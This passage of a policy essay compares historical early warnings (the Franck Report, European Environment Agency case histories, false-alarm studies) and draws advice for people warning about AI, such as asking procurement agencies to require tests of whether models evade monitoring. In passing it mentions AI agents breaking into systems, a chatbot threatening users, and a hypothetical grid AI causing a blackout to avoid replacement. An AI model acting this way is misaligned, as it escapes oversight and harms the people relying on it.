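By June 1945 the bomb was nearly ready. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written on behalf of a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. It proposed first showing the weapon to the world in an uninhabited place, which the committee thought would make an international agreement easier to reach. It also appealed to American interests by pointing out that a country with its people and industry packed into a few cities would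 be at a disadvantage in an arms race.

James Franck, the chairman, took the report to Washington the next day to present it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but one of Stimson's aides misled Franck, according to the Nuclear Museum. The government's scientific advisers considered a technical demonstration but concluded that none would persuade Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

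The Einstein–Szilard letter of 1939 and the Franck Report of 1945 both made specific requests, came from eminent physicists and went to a government that could grant them. The government acted on the letter, which offered the prospect of a weapon, but not on the report, which asked for restraint in using it. This supports the idea that self-interest matters, and that a specific request to someone with the power to grant it isn't enough. But the letter was also easier to act on, because Roosevelt only had to set up a committee, whereas following the report would have meant holding back a weapon that had already cost about $2 billion, in the middle of a war. Access differed too, since Alexander Sachs could present the letter to Roosevelt in person, while James Franck couldn't get past an aide.

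Szilard also campaigned for restraint before the bomb existed, urging physicists to keep fission research secret. Using this campaign for the comparison removes some of the difference in timing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a finding by Katja Grace that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. This comparison is also flawed, because Szilard was asking scattered scientists to cooperate rather than asking one president to sign something.

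After the war, the American government proposed international control of nuclear technology, much as Franck's committee had wanted. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. One explanation in Hatz's review is that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to make the American lead permanent. By the same explanation, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted few other countries to have that ability. States can therefore agree to restraint, but they are much more likely to do so when it serves their interests.

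### Thirty-four histories from the European Environment Agency

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers a much larger set of cases. Experts on 14 hazards, including asbestos and overfishing, identified the early warnings and described how people had used or ignored them. The editors asked them to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that effective action often came decades after the warning, and sometimes more than a century after.

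The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added 20 cases. Its authors answered seven set questions, and other specialists reviewed their chapters. Five of the 34 cases in the two volumes involved precautionary action, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*:

- the European ban on hormones in cattle feed
- European rules on genetically modified organisms
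- France's 1984 ban on TBT, a poison in boat paint
- France's 1999 ban on Gaucho, an insecticide for coating seeds
- the European ban on some antibiotics used to make farm animals grow faster

France's ban on Gaucho doesn't count as a response to an early warning as defined here, because people were already seeing harm. French beekeepers had been reporting since 1994 that their bees were failing to return to the hive. In the first two cases, American exporters bore much of the cost, which fits the idea that governments act more easily when somebody else pays.

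All five concern products that governments were already used to regulating, so officials had the means to act, but they also had the means in several of the failures. By 1961, laboratory experiments had shown that the pesticide DBCP shrank the testicles of rodents. American officials approved it as a fumigant in 1964. They acted only in 1977, after workers at one factory worried that they could not father children and turned out to have few or no sperm. Manufacturers went on selling DBCP abroad.

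Officials could move quickly once there were victims. The European Environment Agency counts three cases in which four to seven people with very rare cancers or low sperm counts were enough to bring prompt regulation: the pesticide DBCP; vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastic; and DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women. A rare illness in a small group is easy to trace to its cause, but an early warning, by definition, comes before there are such victims.

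Leaded petrol shows that sound warnings can fail to stop a profitable product. At an American hearing in 1925, many experts warned that adding lead to fuel would damage health. An alcohol additive worked equally well, and experts considered it cleaner. The United States chose lead anyway and exported the practice, and no country began to phase it out until the 1970s. For most of that time, the industry and the researchers it paid carried out nearly all the studies.

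The agency lists opposition from powerful companies first among its reasons for delay. In the seven cases, warners seemed able to overcome opposition in a few years. The difference may be that most of the agency's 34 cases concern goods already on sale, whereas four of the seven warnings concerned things nobody could yet sell or use. The CFC case, which is most like the agency's cases, also had the longest fight.

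### The search for false alarms

The editors of the first volume looked for false alarms as well, and invited industry to send examples, but none seemed suitable to them. Before the second volume, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature for cases that critics had called needless regulation. Their definition required that regulators had acted and that later science gave "high confidence", at least 67 per cent, that the suspected risk was absent. Sorting the full list of 88 by the verdicts in Hansen and Tickner's chapter gives these totals:

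| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. They make up 4 of the 88 cases, but that total includes unsettled cases, which can't count for either side. Among only the cases found to be real risks or false alarms, the share is 4 out of 32, or one in eight. If half of the unsettled cases eventually prove harmless, it rises to 20 out of 64, nearly a third. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objects that Hansen and Tickner's judgement of what counts as high confidence is subjective. They accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by the general result.

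Recombinant DNA is missing from the list of false alarms, though it probably meets the definition, since the NIH restricted the work and the feared epidemics never appeared. The researchers found their cases mostly through authors who were complaining about regulation, and few people complain about rules that an agency quietly relaxes, so there may be many more false alarms like it.

The 11 alarms that led to no regulation include some that did not warrant it, such as the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. Health agencies were right to continue recommending the vaccine.

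### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy ask why decision-makers ignore accurate predictions. They call the people who make these predictions Cassandras, after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that they started with experts who turn up in investigations after disasters. One was Ivor van Heerden, who had modelled storm surges and concluded that the New Orleans levees could not withstand a hurricane like Katrina. Another was an accountant who had predicted the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fund.

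Clarke and Eddy used these cases to build a "Cassandra Coefficient", which covers the warner, the problem, the decision-makers and the critics. In *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review of their book, Garber (2017) explains that the coefficient has 24 factors and no formula, so an analyst has to weigh them by judgement. The factors include a danger that has never occurred, officials who each think someone else is responsible, a crowded agenda, decision-makers who can't follow the technical evidence, and a warner with an off-putting personality.

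Several of these would help explain the failures among the seven cases, but they also describe some of the successes. Nobody had seen an ozone hole, an engineered epidemic or a mirror bacterium when the warnings appeared, but rules followed. In a talk that MIT News reported, Clarke added that decision-makers often ask which other experts agree. The biologists' warning about mirror life already carried 38 signatures.

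Clarke and Eddy can't show that their factors cause neglect, because they drew those factors from cases where people ignored the experts. An off-putting personality, for example, may be just as common among people whose warnings led to action. *Book review* (2018), on the blog Bayesian Investor, says Clarke and Eddy chose their warnings with above-average skill but never convincingly explained how. Their list is useful for suggesting what to look for, but to test it, someone would have to score a set of warnings before knowing how they turned out.

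Clarke and Eddy also want a National Warning Office in the White House to look for neglected dangers. Such an office might have noticed DBCP in 1961. But several parts of the government examined nuclear winter at length, so a failure to notice it was not the problem.

### Events that lead to treaties

An alarming event can prompt governments to act when an argument cannot, though it doesn't always lead to a treaty. After an explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, governments agreed within five months on two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to no treaty. After COVID-19 killed millions of people, governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and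 does not include the United States.

Comparing these events with the ozone hole suggests five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

1. A trusted international body already exists.
2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The main governments' interests point the same way.
5. Someone has a workable solution ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency could draft a treaty and already had the Soviet Union as a member, and nobody doubted where the fallout had come from. Three Mile Island did not meet the third condition, because the problem stayed in Pennsylvania. During the pandemic, governments had the World Health Organization but quarrelled over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines.

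The ozone treaty fits the five conditions less neatly than people often suppose. Governments signed it before substitutes for CFCs were on the market and while, by Benedick's account, most scientists were still unsure what had caused the hole. A plausible cause and a manageable technical problem were apparently enough. The five conditions also come from only four histories, so, as with the pairs of features, the pattern could be due to luck.

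Three of the conditions overlap with features in the table. An existing body resembles a lever, a ready solution resembles a specific request, and aligned interests are the opposite of rivalry. This overlap somewhat supports the earlier result, though ozone appears in both comparisons. However, the conditions apply to treaties, and three of the four cases of action among the seven involved national or regional rules, which did not require any harm, cross-border or otherwise.

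AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events from several technologies and the policies that followed, and notes that the research on some of them was light. Two of its examples are evidence that grant conditions matter. Americans learned in 1971 that researchers had deliberately infected mentally ill children with hepatitis, and in 1972 that others had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In 1974 Congress passed a law that led institutions receiving federal money to set up review boards for experiments on people.

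Other entries show that an event can lead to rules about something else. The AI Impacts list links mad cow disease in Britain, which had nothing to do with genetic modification, to the rise in European opposition to genetically modified food in the late 1990s. Three Mile Island did too little harm to measure, but it reinforced an existing move to tighten nuclear safety rules.

### Is action really rare?

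The larger collections of cases seem to show that warnings rarely lead to action. The European Environment Agency found precautionary action in 5 of 34 cases, and Clarke writes that decision-makers ignored all the past predictions he and Eddy studied. Much of this pattern comes from how the collectors chose their cases.

Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, and institutions act on 20 and ignore 80. Suppose also that disaster follows a fifth of the ignored warnings, and that precautions prevent it in the 20 cases where institutions act. A researcher who starts from disasters and looks for people who predicted them will find 16 warnings, none of which led to action. The researcher would measure a rate of action of zero, although the true rate in this invented example is 20 per cent.

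Hindsight also makes ignored warnings look better than they were. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader who replied to Clarke's article in The Pennsylvania Gazette, pointed out that he could start a blog for every major city and predict an economic crash in each. He would be right about a few, but people should still have ignored him.

Counting forgotten warnings could make action look either rarer or more common, because agencies also handle warnings routinely. A regulator that refuses a new drug until the maker has tested it further, or requires protective equipment before a factory starts making a new chemical, is acting on harm that nobody has observed. Histories rarely cover these decisions. If they count as action on early warnings, such action is common, and the claim that it is rare applies only to warnings that no agency already has the job of handling.

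Even a famous warning can look like a failure after four years and still be followed by action later. In December 2023, the AI Impacts list recorded no significant policy changes from the suspicion that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory. In July 2026, the United States banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

The year 2000 computer bug may have been a false alarm, or precautions may have averted a real danger. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits might read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. According to edie, the European Environment Agency's editors listed the "Y2K Millennium Bug" as a possible false alarm to study later. Some countries that spent far less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few failures, which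 suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries could use software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired, which may explain why they had few failures.

For these reasons, nobody has established how often early warnings lead to action. The evidence is better for two narrower claims. Institutions often take decades to restrict a product that is already earning money, even when the warning is sound. They also tend to adopt the least burdensome part of warners' proposals, with recombinant DNA as the clearest exception among the seven cases. To measure the rate, a researcher would have to choose warnings without knowing their outcomes, for example by taking every petition a safety agency received in one year and following each for two decades.

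## What follows for people who warn about AI

In the seven cases, action tended to follow when somebody made a specific proposal to a body that already had the power to carry it out. That pattern could be partly luck, so advice based on it needs checking against other evidence. Surveys and experiments about AI provide some, but they mostly measure opinions. They can show that a message fails to change people's opinions, but not that a more popular message would have changed a law.

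### From a vague warning to a request

Suppose a hypothetical group of AI researchers plans to publish the sentence "AI may soon escape human control, and the world must act". No official has to answer this, so the group looks for a body that could do something useful under its existing powers. It chooses the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many of the contracts through which American agencies buy software. Like the NIH in 1976, the GSA can set terms for the people it pays. The group asks the GSA to accept frontier models after 1 July 2027 only from companies that have let an outside evaluator test whether the model can evade the software monitoring it, and have given the GSA the full results.

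| | Vague warning | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to answer | Nobody | The head of the GSA |
| What would count as agreeing | Unclear | A new clause in the contracts |
| When outsiders can check | Never | July 2027 |
| What opponents can attack | The forecast | The cost, the test and the choice of evaluator |
| What it leaves out | Nothing | Models the government does not buy, and what to do about an alarming result |

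The request leaves out much of what the group wants, as the last row shows, and the group would need further requests to cover the rest. But opponents now have to argue about how much a test costs rather than whether AI could end the world, and officials can settle a question about cost. If the GSA refuses, a reporter can ask the agency's head why.

A narrow request may also attract less support. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely American voters about federal oversight of AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent, according to *The AI Safety Majority*. The lowest figure, still a comfortable majority, was for national-security testing of the most capable models, a fairly concrete proposal. A drastic request loses more support. In the institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 66 per cent preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful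 AI, and 21 per cent preferred the ban.

The group should write the contract clause before it publishes anything. Having the text ready does not guarantee action, but a group without one when Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed Congress would have spent those weeks drafting. It would be sensible to prepare two versions, a modest one that officials could adopt now and a more demanding one for when they are frightened.

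### Who should speak

Several of the best-known warnings about AI have come from the people who run AI companies. They can get a meeting with a prime minister, but in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. The question did not cover the companies' researchers or university scientists, whom the public may trust more.

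It is harder to show that a trusted speaker changes minds. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and gave each one of four short passages at random. The four were a passage by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an excerpt from Bill Joy's 2000 essay; a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and a news story that did not mention extinction. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but no passage significantly changed their beliefs. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

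Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about the arguments. Only 21 per cent knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot that resists being switched off. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the less worried experts could equally know less because they had less reason to read about the subject.

Longer contact may change opinions more than a short passage does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and discussion at Harvard University. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. But an audience that starts at 50 per cent is hardly typical, and a survey at the event can't show whether the change lasted. These results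 suggest that the GSA request would probably gain more from a specialist with no shares in an AI company spending an afternoon with the officials who write the contracts than from a famous person's signature.

People who warn about AI should also disclose their interests. Casper and colleagues complain that a 2024 article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy did not mention that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. A researcher who warns about AI without disclosing that they hold shares in an AI company invites the same complaint.

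### Findings and preferences

Carl Sagan's mixing of science and policy helped make nuclear winter a political subject, and something similar may be starting with AI. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The figures are now 61 and 44 per cent. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, but it could still lead conservatives to see the worry as a liberal one.

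One precaution is to publish the evidence separately from the request. In the invented example, the group would first report how often models evaded monitoring in its tests. People who disagree about regulation would sign that report, and only those who support the request to the GSA would sign the request, which would come later. A Republican official could accept the test results without seeming to join a campaign.

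The historical evidence for this advice is weaker than the evidence for naming a body. The biologists' 1974 letter both described the hazard and asked for a moratorium, and it worked. But recombinant DNA did not divide the political parties at the time, and the signers were restricting their own research, so readers had less reason to suspect that politics had shaped the science.

### Dates and probabilities

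Naming a near date may not alarm people any more than naming a distant one, even though it sounds more urgent. In an experiment with 2,440 American adults, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and BaoBao Zhang told some people that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, others 2030 and others 2060. A control group got no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. The experiment took place in March 2024 and concerned jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about warnings of extinction. If the result holds for those warnings too, someone who names an early year risks being wrong in public without making people more alarmed.

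People who warn about AI can limit how much credibility they lose if no catastrophe occurs by stating their warnings as probabilities. Suppose a listener gives equal weight to the views of a warner and a sceptic, and the sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1 per cent. If the warner said 90 per cent and no catastrophe occurs by then, the listener should give the warner's view a weight of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9 per cent. If the warner said 10 per cent, the weight should be 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent, which is almost unchanged from the initial 50 per cent.

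A forecast of a 10 per cent chance of disaster is nearly impossible to refute. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the chance of disaster from very advanced AI is meaningless, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. They are right that nobody can check such a number directly. Someone who warns about AI can partly answer the objection by adding forecasts that can be checked soon, such as whether a public model will evade a particular monitoring system by the end of 2027. If those forecasts keep failing, listeners have a reason to discount the forecast of disaster.

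People who warn about AI can also ask for commitments that don't depend on a date. Officials could agree now that a certain test result will trigger stricter terms, whether it arrives in 2027 or 2040.

### Experiments on framing

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction or about harms closer to everyday life. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

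This method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Only three messages represented each theme, so a single unpopular sentence about an AI therapist greatly lowered the average for mental health. The test also took place before the incidents of 2026, which gave people a concrete picture of a machine escaping control.

In an experiment that tested messages with different emotional tones on 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about extinction raised people's sense of the danger most. A hopeful message increased their support for regulation more, partly because it made them think regulation could work. This fits the advice to attach a request to a warning, since people who hear only about the danger have no proposal to support.

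Campaigners can raise more than one subject. In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the break-in at Hugging Face, and only then future catastrophe. That order worked with all four groups. Focus groups are small, however, and don't show what people do afterwards.

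Starting with jobs carries a risk that none of these tests could measure. The fear of self-copying nanomachines helped produce rules about small particles, and a campaign about jobs and children could similarly produce laws that cover only those issues. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that everyday concerns will make AI matter more to voters, who will then demand broader measures. That may happen, but only if somebody has written those measures into the bill.

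### Wide concern, few laws

Americans are already worried enough about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast (76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans), while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. In the Quinnipiac poll, published on 30 September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

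Congress has nevertheless passed no law on frontier AI, and the polls suggest some reasons. People can have an opinion on an issue without considering it a priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and found that they considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that officials and interest groups usually decide issues that the public ranks low. AI has probably risen in the public's priorities since then, but legislators can safely disappoint worried voters who wouldn't change their vote over the issue.

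Voters also had no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither. Voters disagreed about what they feared, too. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. These fears call for different bills, so a senator who knows that voters agree there should be standards still does not know which bill to support.

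Opponents have more money and a simpler aim, since they only have to prevent a vote. The political fund Leading the Future had raised $140 million, mostly from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to The Verge. Public First Action, which supports safeguards, had $50 million, including $20 million from Anthropic.

This suggests that people who warn about AI gain little by raising the share of worried Americans from 73 to 80 per cent. They would do better to persuade an official with the authority to act, or the voters in one closely contested district.

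### Does it take an incident?

Some people who expect an AI catastrophe think governments will act only after a smaller disaster, or "warning shot". David Krueger, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* with Casper, argues that people can be persuaded without one.

The cases partly support Krueger. The rules on recombinant DNA, CFC sprays and mirror organisms all came before anyone had observed the harm, but the people they restricted had either asked for the rules or could easily comply. None of these cases shows that argument alone can stop a rich industry from doing what it most wants. The European Environment Agency's histories suggest that such industries are usually stopped only after there are victims.

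An incident is not enough to produce action either. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and by December Congress had not passed a law in response. More serious incidents could also be misunderstood. Suppose an AI system that manages a regional power grid causes a blackout so that engineers can't replace it. The utility first blames a storm, then a faulty update. Investigators identify the real cause eight months later, when newspapers have stopped covering the blackout and the utility's lawyers are disputing every finding. People would treat the blackout as a warning about AI only if they had already heard that AI systems might resist replacement. Officials would also need an existing proposal to know what to do.

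The two sides therefore agree on more than they seem to, since explaining the danger and drafting rules is useful whether or not an incident occurs. They disagree about whether to push for the demanding rule now or wait for an incident. Pushing now may use up goodwill on a bill that fails. Waiting makes sense only if the first serious accident is small enough to learn from, which people who believe in the extreme danger have no grounds to assume. It seems better to publish the demanding draft now, ask officials to adopt a less demanding one, and propose the demanding one again after any incident.

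### Proof first, or rules that produce proof

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to wait until they understood AI's "marginal risks", the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems. "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy", a 2024 article, took the milder position that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.

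Casper and colleagues reply that governments that wait for evidence can prevent it from appearing. Companies hold most of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put known dangers in writing, because an opponent could later use the document in court.

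Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. The researchers accept that a lack of information can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registering models with the government, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they judged that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI. California has since adopted several of the others.

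The argument is convincing for process rules, and the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, since the seventeen authors objected only to heavier commitments. But it doesn't establish when governments know enough to go further. Casper and colleagues criticise the seventeen for setting milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, that are too vague for anyone to tell whether they have been met. Their own approach could have the same problem. The American ban on CFC sprays removed the pressure to regulate refrigerators, and a law that requires reports could similarly satisfy the public while companies keep releasing the models described in them. A process rule should therefore specify what finding would lead to a substantive rule.

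### Objections to raising the alarm

Critics suspect that AI companies that warn their products could end the world are also advertising how powerful those products are. They add that large companies can afford expensive rules that would ruin small competitors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that the warnings caused the investment boom, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investors and the investment then made people worry. Brockman's money also counts against the idea that the whole industry wants regulation, though it is still quite possible that one company wants rules that suit it. People who warn about AI can reduce the suspicion by asking for measures that would cost large developers money and exempt small ones. The GSA clause only partly does this, because a new company might struggle to pay for an evaluator, so the group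 should ask the government to cover that expense for small firms.

Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Dramatic warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present problems. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results do not show how institutions divide their money and attention. A committee with four days left in session may struggle to debate two bills, even if people are worried about both problems. The GSA request would compete less for legislators' time, because it does not need Congress.

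The charge that alarm speeds up a race is harder to answer. Essays about superintelligence did encourage people to found AI companies, and President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Voters appear less worried about that. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that 1,741 registered voters consistently preferred rules even at the risk of losing the American lead. But voters do not set the policy themselves. The better reply is that the companies already exist and know what the technology might be worth, so another warning adds little to their motives. It would add even less if it left out how powerful the winner would be and stressed that nobody benefits from being first to build a system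 they cannot control.

Early rules can also cover the wrong systems. Several laws and proposals apply only to models that cost more than a certain amount or take more than a certain amount of computing to train, and both are poor guides to danger. Casper and colleagues reply that a poorly chosen threshold does little harm in a process rule, because it only makes some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. That is true of harmless models above the threshold but not of dangerous ones below it, which will become more common as developers learn to do more with less computing. Experts therefore need to review thresholds regularly, as they did the limits in the Montreal Protocol. People who warn about AI should include such a review in their original request, with a date and a named body to carry it out, because few people will campaign for one later.
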